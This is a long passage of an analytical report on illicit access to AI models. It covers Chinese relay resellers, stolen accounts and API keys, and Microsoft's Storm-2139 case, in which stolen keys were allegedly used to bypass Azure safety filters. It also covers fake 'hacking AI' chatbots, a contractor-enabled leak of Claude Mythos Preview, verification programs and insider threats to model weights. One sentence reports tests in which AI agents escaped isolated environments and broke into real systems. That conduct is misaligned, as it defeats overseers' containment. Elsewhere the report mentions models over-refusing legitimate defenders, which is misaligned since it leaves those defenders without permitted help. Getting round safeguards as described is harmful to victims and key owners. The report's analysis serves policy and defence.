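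In Team Cymru's traffic data, seventeen relays sent Anthropic about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4 gigabytes back. The researchers said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the messages and so couldn't confirm distillation. Programmers might produce the same imbalance, because a coding assistant sends long files to the model and often gets back a few changed lines.

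Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) has a similar problem. The company, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rise in the days after an American model comes out. The rise could come from AI companies rushing to copy the model or from programmers keen to try it.

Qian is probably right about who most of the customers are, but one company training a model may send more requests than a thousand hobbyists, and nobody has published a breakdown of token use by type of customer. The distinction would matter less if relays do sell their logs, because an AI company could then train on the requests of ordinary programmers without sending any of its own, even if all the companies' accounts were removed.

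The security agencies mostly describe companies copying a rival to save time and money, although they call the distillation "malicious". This copying breaks Anthropic's terms but doesn't show that the companies intend to harm anyone. The danger is that malicious actors could get the copied models, which Anthropic expects to lack its safeguards. If a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them.

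### What a developer can still see

When someone uses Claude directly, Anthropic can link a harmful request to an account, a payment and an internet address. If the request comes through a relay, all three may belong to the relay or its suppliers, which makes bans much less effective. If 1,000 customers share 100 accounts, closing one account removes 1% of the relay's capacity and none of its customers. Qian says suppliers can replace a banned proxy within hours.

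Relays also make it harder to monitor activity across accounts. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across many conversations, has exposed a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. With a relay, an account no longer corresponds to one person, since one customer's requests may go through several accounts and one account may carry requests from many customers. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks involving AI, warns that this mixing can make malicious activity hard to detect.

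Some safeguards work without knowing who the customer is. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon checks the text of a request, whoever sent it. Large operations can also leave traces despite the relay. Anthropic says it linked one campaign to Moonshot by matching the requests' metadata with the public profiles of senior staff. Someone who asks 20 careful questions leaves far less data to match.

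### Whether a terrorist could use a relay

Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same route to reach a frontier model and build a biological weapon without being tracked. No public source appears to document a terrorist doing so. MITRE lists cyberattacks and phishing as possible uses of resold access. The evidence is better for hackers, who also buy stolen accounts directly.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because relays hide the information that would reveal one. Someone could plausibly reach the model anonymously, but building the weapon would also require answers that Anthropic's filters are designed to block and someone with the laboratory skill to use them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

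A relay is also a risky place to discuss a secret plan, because the operator can read and store every message. Some customers fear fraud or blackmail from leaked data. Many pay through WeChat or Alipay, which leaves a record that Chinese police could presumably use, though 40 of the 100 services in Chainalysis' survey accepted cryptocurrency. A cautious terrorist might prefer an open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody else sees the questions, unless the frontier model could do something important that the open one couldn't.

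The terrorist route is possible but probably not the main danger from resale. A more likely problem is that Anthropic catches someone misusing Claude and closes their account, but they return through a relay as one customer among thousands.

### What identity checks have achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. The check applies to certain uses of Claude and to accounts that Anthropic's systems flag. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman describes identity verification as one of several detection systems.

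The check has not ended the trade. Alibaba's alleged campaign began on 22 April and ran for more than six weeks. Lenhard found relays selling at deep discounts in June, and the offices in Haidian were busy in October. When American companies had earlier tightened access in response to DeepSeek's distillation, Chinese users kept using their models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to a House committee report described by ASIS International.

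Qian says that access controls raise the cost of getting in and so create a profitable business for anyone who can lower it. This is plausible, but the available prices don't clearly show it. Lenhard's figures from after the check are lower than Qian's usual range, but they cover only the ten cheapest relays, so they don't show that the typical price fell. Suppliers may have paid more for accounts while relays absorbed the extra cost or cheated more. Measuring the check's effect would require prices for the same relays before and after April.

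An identity check does much more against resellers when the developer also finds and closes their accounts quickly. Qian mentions an earlier black market in which people's iris scans for another company's identity system sold for under $30. For a rough calculation, suppose that a verified Claude account costs a relay an extra $30. If customers use $2,000 worth of tokens before Anthropic closes the account, the check adds 1.5 cents to the cost of each dollar's worth, which a relay that charges 14 cents can afford. If Anthropic closes the account after $200 worth, the check adds 15 cents, which is more than the relay charges.

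The trade also harms people outside it. According to Qian, agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity checks in person. Those who sell their faces and documents for a few dollars may later find that somebody has used them to open bank accounts or take out loans in their names.

Anthropic could also reduce resellers' profit directly by giving less free credit or limiting how much a flat-rate plan covers. This would raise relay prices without requiring anyone to show a passport, but honest subscribers who use their plans heavily would also pay more.

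## Stolen accounts and "hacking AI" sold to criminals

The relays in China sell Claude and ChatGPT mostly to people who want help with their code. Other sellers advertise on criminal forums. Some offer stolen access to commercial models, and others offer chatbots they describe as AI built for crime. The stolen access is often real, but the chatbots may be little more than free models renamed to sound dangerous.

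### Stolen logins and keys

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that thefts of AI accounts and computing power had risen sharply that year. Sellers were offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese report of the interview. Some promised a free replacement if the AI company banned the account.

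The top Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. Under a guarantee, the seller bears the cost of each ban. If the AI company closed stolen accounts after a week, a seller would need about four a month to honour a $6 sale, and would lose money unless each cost less than $1.50. The deepest discounts and the guarantees may come from different sellers, but a seller could only profitably offer both if stolen accounts were very cheap.

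Criminals steal passwords in bulk. In early 2025 a user of the hacking site BreachForums claimed to have 20 million OpenAI accounts for sale, a number nobody has confirmed. Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, thinks the logins most likely came from malware that steals passwords from people's computers, not from a breach at OpenAI. Some buyers may want the owner's old chats more than the model, because the chats can contain personal details, company code and internal documents. Counts of stolen accounts may therefore overstate how many criminals want to use the AI.

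An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer's software to the developer. Developers usually bill API customers for what they use, so whoever has the key can run up charges in someone else's name. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool whose seller doesn't host a model. Instead, the tool uses stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys to look for weaknesses in other people's computers. The security firm Bitsight found it while studying thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026.

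The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. A finding is a reported fault, not a break-in, and automated scanners report many trivial ones. But Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate, and it expects criminals to start selling stolen keys solely for running such scanners.

The key's owner loses far more than the seller gains. At a 97% discount, the buyer pays 3 cents for each dollar of use, so the owner could owe about $33 for every dollar the seller earns. This figure excludes any harm to the people whose computers the buyer attacks.

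### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented sellers of stolen access belong to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users.

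The proposed text of Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used customers' stolen API keys to access the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. They then allegedly bypassed its safety filters and generated thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft says the defendants' network collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed.

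This did not require help from anyone inside Microsoft or OpenAI. The customers who exposed their keys were careless and gained nothing. Microsoft restricts the Azure OpenAI Service to customers who meet its criteria, but a key only identifies which customer to bill. Anyone who steals it can use the service under that customer's approval, so know-your-customer checks do little once a key is stolen.

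The complaint describes seven users. Four allegedly made abusive images. The other three gained access but did not appear to generate anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so some users may not have been malicious. But Microsoft says the providers gave buyers detailed instructions for producing illicit images. If the allegations are true, the providers knowingly supplied people who meant to harm others, which nobody has shown of Ding or of Supermicro's co-founder.

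The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Most of the known defendants lived abroad, but Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had authority over them partly because the organisations that manage .org and .net addresses are based in the state. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, people in the network's chat channels speculated about who the defendants were and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users and that the group might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of service. The sender may have been trying to get a rival into trouble, so these figures are weak evidence of the network's size.

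There is no public sign of an arrest or a final judgment. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against an Illinois resident to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and in February 2025 it was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, says the seizures cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no arrests in this case, though it records arrests or prison sentences in two others.

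The seizure may have interrupted these sellers more than it deterred others. If a seller in Iran or Vietnam loses only a website, they risk little by opening another. Google's account of the market in September 2026 suggests that many sellers are willing to take that risk.

### WormGPT and its imitators

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a programmer named Rafael Morais launched WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that would help with scam emails and malware. Big Think reports that Morais later claimed more than 200 users had paid at least €500 (about $540) a month, and that some had paid up to €5,000 for a private installation. If 200 people had subscribed at the same time, he would have earned at least €100,000 a month. He gave up the business within months, which would be surprising if he was earning that much, though he did so around the time the journalist Brian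 Krebs revealed his identity.

Morais said he had meant WormGPT to be uncensored, not malicious. No prosecutor charged him, and it is unclear whether his customers did any damage. FraudGPT appeared a month after WormGPT and reportedly gained more than 3,000 paying subscribers. Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. One of their products was a version of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that someone had manipulated to bypass its rules.

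The Russian security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University examined leaked source code from one "hacking AI" service, according to Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (December 2026). The service had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid. Sellers on criminal markets were charging between $60 and $700 for access to such services.

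The customers got an open-weight model made by the French company Mistral, with hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions. It drew its answers from publicly available cybersecurity articles. The advertisements had promised automatic scanning for weaknesses and computer viruses that change form to avoid detection, but neither feature existed.

Positive Technologies sells protection against hackers, so it has a commercial reason to exaggerate threats, but this finding makes the threat look smaller, which is some reason to believe it. A more serious limitation is that the researchers examined only one service, so the result doesn't show that every criminal chatbot is a fake. That service may also be atypical, because a seller careless enough to leak the code may have been unusually careless about the product.

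The service was also a small business, taking in between $12,000 and $140,000 if each of the 200 customers paid once at a price within the reported range. By comparison, Williams received about $1.3 million from one buyer.

Fakes can survive in this market because buyers can't easily judge the goods before paying and can't go to the police afterwards. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car trade. Suppose a working hacking tool is worth $700 to a buyer, a fake is worth nothing and half of all sellers offer fakes. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than $350. A developer who needs $500 to cover the cost of a real tool then leaves the market, so the share of fakes rises and the price falls again.

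Sellers of stolen accounts have less trouble with this, because buyers can immediately check whether a login works, and a guarantee covers them if the login later stops working.

### A ransomware seller whose product worked

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a seller based in Britain who used Claude to write real ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the core parts without Claude, and it closed the account.

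These prices overlap with those of the fake chatbots, but these buyers got finished ransomware that could do harm without Claude. Closing the account could therefore hinder new versions but not disable copies already sold. Anthropic reported the goods and their prices but did not describe any attacks by buyers, so the harm is unknown.

The prices suggest that the ransomware was not especially scarce. Williams's first contract, at about $240,000, was worth 200 times as much as the most expensive ransomware package. A zero-day exploit for a well-defended device may have few substitutes, whereas a criminal who wants ransomware has many suppliers.

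Other criminals have used AI-written ransomware themselves. In 2024 FunkSec, a group with apparently limited technical skill, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang, according to Global Initiative. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code. Such rankings often count victims that the gangs claim, so FunkSec may have done less damage than its rank implies. Still, the case is reasonable evidence that people with little skill can produce working criminal software with a capable model.

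### What sellers can offer when open models are free

Open-weight models seem to leave these sellers with little to sell. The service whose code leaked was selling an open-weight model that its customers could have downloaded for free.

Bitsight found that forum mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply between February and August 2026, especially among skilled hackers, and that some members were removing the models' safeguards themselves.

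| Topic on the 16 forums | Change in mentions, February–August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tricking models into ignoring their rules | Up by about three-quarters |
| AI agents and related techniques | Up 67% |
| AI in general | Up 45% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT | Down 8.7% |
| Ransomware | Down 49% |

These figures measure how much criminals discuss a topic, not how much crime they commit. The fall in mentions of ransomware, for example, is probably due in part to police action and to criminals moving to private channels. Mentions of criminal chatbots fell about as much as mentions of phishing, so the drop is only weak evidence that the chatbots' customers have left. But it does show that interest in these chatbots has not grown along with interest in AI.

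Buyers may still pay for access to a stronger model. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, a lag that can matter a great deal when the newest models are improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. If both models are closed and the estimated lag is right, open-weight models will match them between May 2027 and January 2028. Until then, an outsider who wanted the same ability would have to steal or buy access and still get past the developer's safeguards.

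A seller's advantage is therefore temporary, but each new closed model renews it. Stopping sales of stolen access would also help only temporarily, by giving defenders some extra months to find and fix weaknesses before the same ability became free.

Sellers can also charge for convenience, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and take some knowledge to set up. One reseller in Bitsight's study offered GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the model's developer, evidently expecting people to pay for a model they could download. But beginners who want convenience are also the easiest to cheat, because they are the least able to recognise a relabelled free model.

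The third possible attraction is cover, because an attacker who uses someone else's model or key stays anonymous, avoids bans and leaves the owner to pay. The security company Symantec set up a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI model, and it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings.

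This is a good reason to prefer a stolen account to one in the attacker's own name, but running an open-weight model on a private computer hides the attacker better. Buying access can even reduce a criminal's privacy. Earlier in 2026, someone breached a service called WormGPT and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. Morais had closed the original WormGPT in 2023, so these users were presumably customers of an imitator.

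Free models give people who can install software much less reason to buy a criminal chatbot. They are a much weaker substitute for stolen access to the newest closed models. They also don't replace finished products like the ransomware, which buyers can use without having to work with a model themselves.

### How much the trade adds to attacks

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported in a post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs that security specialists had written to test their own defences. These programs let an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combined them "with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

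*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks put services out of action and others gave intruders a foothold in a network. One of the programs was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

But the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities, though the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. The programs also cause a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can easily detect them, at least for now. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

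The agency had given a slightly different impression three weeks earlier, on 3 November, when its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. At that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old flaws, or if some AI-assisted attacks replaced ones that people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

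Hultquist worries that stolen access gives attackers an economic advantage, because defenders pay full price for their AI. That advantage could lead to more attacks. For example, if an attempt uses $50 worth of tokens at official prices and a successful break-in earns $10,000, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 200 succeeds. At a 97% discount, each attempt costs $1.50, and the attacker needs only one success in roughly 6,700. Even targets that are unlikely to be breached then become worth trying, which fits the NCSC's description of exhaustive, persistent attacks.

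That comparison exaggerates the sellers' contribution, because an attacker who couldn't buy stolen access could switch to an open-weight model. If the open model cost $5 per attempt and worked equally well, the attacker would break even at one success in 2,000 attempts. The sellers would then be responsible only for attacks with success rates between one in 6,700 and one in 2,000. Their contribution would be larger if the stolen model succeeded more often than the open one, as a frontier model might against a well-defended target.

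The NCSC named open models and illegal resellers as alternatives but did not say how many attackers used each. Without that figure, the most reasonable judgement is that sellers of stolen access make attacks somewhat cheaper and more frequent, but that much of the recent rise could have happened without them. Fully automated crime still seems to be a small share of documented cases. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined 55 documented cases involving AI and cyberattacks, and only five described models acting with little or no human direction. Not all five were crimes, since they included lawful searches for flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into real systems.

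## Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

Most of the logins that criminals sell give access to models that any paying customer can use. Anthropic allowed only about 50 organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small online group had been using it since the day of the announcement, with the help of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. No one in the group is known to have sold access, but someone with the same access could have done so.

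### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes its hacking ability to its broader skill at understanding and changing complex software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model on launch* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working exploits, including one that combined four browser flaws to get past both barriers that normally confine a malicious web page. Writing such an exploit would usually take experts months. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways to take over a computer remotely and received finished exploits the next morning.

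Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). That count doesn't show how many an attacker could have exploited. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", but by then OpenAI had a restricted cybersecurity model of its own.

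Anthropic privately warned senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year, according to an Axios report relayed by Fortune (2026). The company decided to give the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them.

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any one of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.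 New members also had to meet its security requirements before using the model.

### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The unauthorized users met in a private Discord channel where members hunt for information about unreleased models. According to the extracts in Slashdot's post of the same title, one person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work testing them. The group used this access and online research to reach Mythos Preview on 7 April.

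The members showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not sent Mythos any requests related to hacking. They built simple websites instead, partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Its statement did not confirm the contractor's role, what the group had done with the model or whether the group had lost access. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* described the investigation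 as ongoing, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a result since.

The live demonstration makes it likely that the group had access. The claim that the group used it harmlessly is weaker, because Bloomberg's source appears to have been the contractor, who had an obvious reason to play down what happened. Anthropic may have records that would settle the point, but it has published nothing from them.

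### The same opening for a seller

Like Williams and Ding, the contractor was an insider, but the reported motive was curiosity, and nothing public suggests that the group's members meant to harm anyone. Publicity may have encouraged them. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge".

But a contractor may be cheaper to bribe than an executive, because contractors often have less to lose. If a contractor expects a 10% chance of being caught and losing a year's pay of $100,000, Becker's model implies that any offer above about $10,000 makes a sale worthwhile, although fear of prosecution would raise that price. The first exploit Williams sold went for about $240,000, so a buyer who got one exploit of the same value from Mythos would recover a $10,000 bribe 24 times over.

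The group had two weeks before Bloomberg's story appeared, and Anthropic's engineers had needed one night to get working exploits. A buyer who got exploits during those two weeks would still have had them after losing the login.

Anthropic has the most reason to look for hacking requests, so a buyer would have been easier to notice in one respect. But some contractors are paid to test models' hacking ability, and a buyer's requests could pass for theirs. What this contractor was testing is not public. A seller would also have had no reason to talk to a journalist, so the incident might have stayed secret for much longer if the access had been sold.

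David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, concluded from the group's success that China must already have had the model. A foreign government plausibly tried to get it, but Lindner offered no evidence that one succeeded, and a spy would first have needed to recruit a contractor or steal a login.

### Applying for the less restricted version

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, but security teams and life scientists have to apply for Mythos. A seller can therefore get the extra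 abilities through an approved account, without stealing a secret model.

OpenAI started a similar programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later divided it into tiers (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). It is now called Daybreak. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on OpenAI's help page and published contract terms for Daybreak.

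| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tier | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations, governments and individual adults |
| Higher tiers | Organisations only: Red Team Access (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25) | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
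| What applicants provide | Photo ID, business details and a description of their security work. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff | Identity, details of the organisation and the intended use |
| Monitoring | Automated checks, with people reviewing the warnings. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default | OpenAI monitors use, and customers must report suspected misuse immediately |
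| Response to abuse | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access | OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund and take legal action |

Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences. Anthropic asks these applicants for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is sensible, given that Ding allegedly gave his investors a false reference. But for background checks and most other security measures, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own declaration.

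Both programmes also include measures to make stolen logins less useful. Anthropic's basic tier requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. OpenAI has required individual members to use physical security keys since September.

The monitoring has gaps. Some customers have an exemption that lets them use the programme without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic keeps the other customers' data for 30 days, which may be too short if a sale comes to light slowly. Trenchant, for example, took two and a half years to learn of Williams's leak. In such a case, Anthropic would have deleted the records by then unless its automated checks had flagged the requests and it had kept them for longer.

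### What an approved user could sell

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and getting around login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model at the time, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The results suggest that a criminal who wanted this kind of help would have gained almost nothing from a Blue login and a great deal from a Red one. It makes sense that both companies let more people into the basic tier and ask for more evidence above it.

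Stronger login checks don't stop a willing insider. An approved tester could type in a buyer's requests at work and send the answers home, and every request would come from an approved person on an approved device. The company would then have to notice that the requests had nothing to do with the tester's job, which is hard when the job is to write exploits.

OpenAI's contract forbids customers from sharing or selling access. Customers must also pay for third-party claims that arise when someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limit on liability doesn't apply (OpenAI). Employers therefore have a strong financial reason to supervise their staff. An employee who sells access owes OpenAI nothing under this contract, so only the employer or the courts can punish the seller.

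Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to give people the model's help without letting them instruct it directly. A customer's security product runs Mythos in the background and returns only a result, such as a suggested fix or an alert. A user who can't write requests to the model has much less to sell. The results can still be sensitive, because a report of a serious, unpatched flaw in widely used software would interest brokers who buy exploits.

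### Whether more partners mean more leaks

Lindner said that thousands of people at the partner companies had probably had access to Mythos Preview and that a leak "was bound to happen". The number is a guess, but the current limits allow a rough check. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after June, and Anthropic is moving them to Specialized Access, which allows 25 users each, or up to about 5,000 people in total. With that many users, the chance of at least one sale each year would be about 39% at the earlier rate of one seller per 10,000 people a year, and 0.5% at one per million.

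Lindner is right that every partner adds some risk, but the April incident is poor evidence for it. Access reportedly came through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and no one has reported that a Glasswing partner leaked anything. Anthropic would have had the same weak point even if it had given the model to no customers. Stricter customer vetting would not have fixed it, because a developer also has to control what its suppliers can access.

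OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it uses them alongside other safeguards. This is reasonable, because vetting can be worthwhile if it keeps out most malicious applicants and makes the rest easier to trace, even if an occasional insider gets past it.

### Defenders left outside

Restricting a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, Axios reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect essential services from hackers, did not have access to Mythos. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not published a full list of partners. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, was already using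 the model.

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 Glasswing members were at most 0.1% of them. That share understates the benefit, because one repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so giving more people a model that finds them would not have improved security proportionally.

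The objection was strongest in April, when outsiders had no version of the model. They can now use Fable for everyday security work, although its safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still getting frequent refusals from the leading models in August. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its basic tier within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has slowed those reviews.

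These delays matter more as other developers catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. A defender still waiting for approval by then will have missed the head start that the restriction was meant to provide.

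### Who decides whom to trust

Security companies compete partly on how quickly they find flaws, so a developer that chooses who gets the best model can affect who wins customers. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Developers also have a commercial interest in selective access, because it lets them charge for a model they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

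An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for refusing applicants, including the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities or that a government will force a customer to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which would presumably include Williams's employer, Trenchant. This caution looks reasonable after his case, but such a broad rule will also turn away companies whose staff have done nothing wrong.

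Mistakes are hard to correct when the company that made them also reviews complaints about them. In August, OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after finding an error in its verification process. Affected users could reapply with no guarantee of regaining access, but OpenAI otherwise allowed no retries or appeals at the time. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it still makes the decision itself.

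Letting a government decide who gets access would not necessarily be fairer. The US government already helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access. It also used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5, then approved its return for a set of American organisations. Defenders abroad had no vote in either decision. In April Anthropic was suing the Defense Department for blacklisting it, which is some reason to worry about political influence over who gets access. A more modest change would be an independent appeals panel, which could review refusals using the evidence applicants had already submitted. The companies could also publish how many applicants they reject and why, without giving anyone new access.

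## How AI companies guard models against their own staff

The contractor who helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview had access to the model but apparently not to its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defined the five security levels usually used to judge how well companies guard weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, so the report's advice on hackers probably draws on more expertise than its advice on bribed employees.

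### What each level should withstand

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds against staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training and a record of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists and insiders | Background checks, approval by two people, caps on who can copy the weights |
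| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Closer monitoring of staff, integrity tests, a 24-hour wait before sensitive changes to code |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters the weights' storage area |

RAND first counts insiders as attackers at level 3. A company at level 2 could meet every requirement for that level and still have no plan for an employee who takes a bribe, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for such a company. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5.

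The level of security a company needs also depends on who might bribe its staff. A criminal gang may offer money or threaten violence. An intelligence agency can also train people before they apply for a job. Because many employers look for similar qualities, the agency can send someone it trained years ago to a company it has only recently taken an interest in. Background checks are weakest against agents who have prepared to pass them.

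Buyers can also lie about who they are. RAND describes recruiters who adapt their story to the employee, for example by posing as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive. Others offer to pay employees to try out a "demo product". An employee deceived in this way may help a malicious actor without deciding to sell anything or knowing that they are committing a crime, so the threat of prison does little to deter them.

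RAND's levels are still in use, and nothing appears to have replaced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended them to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. The paper cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would need nearly three times as many chips to keep up, so a buyer who can't get chips has good reason to pay for better methods.

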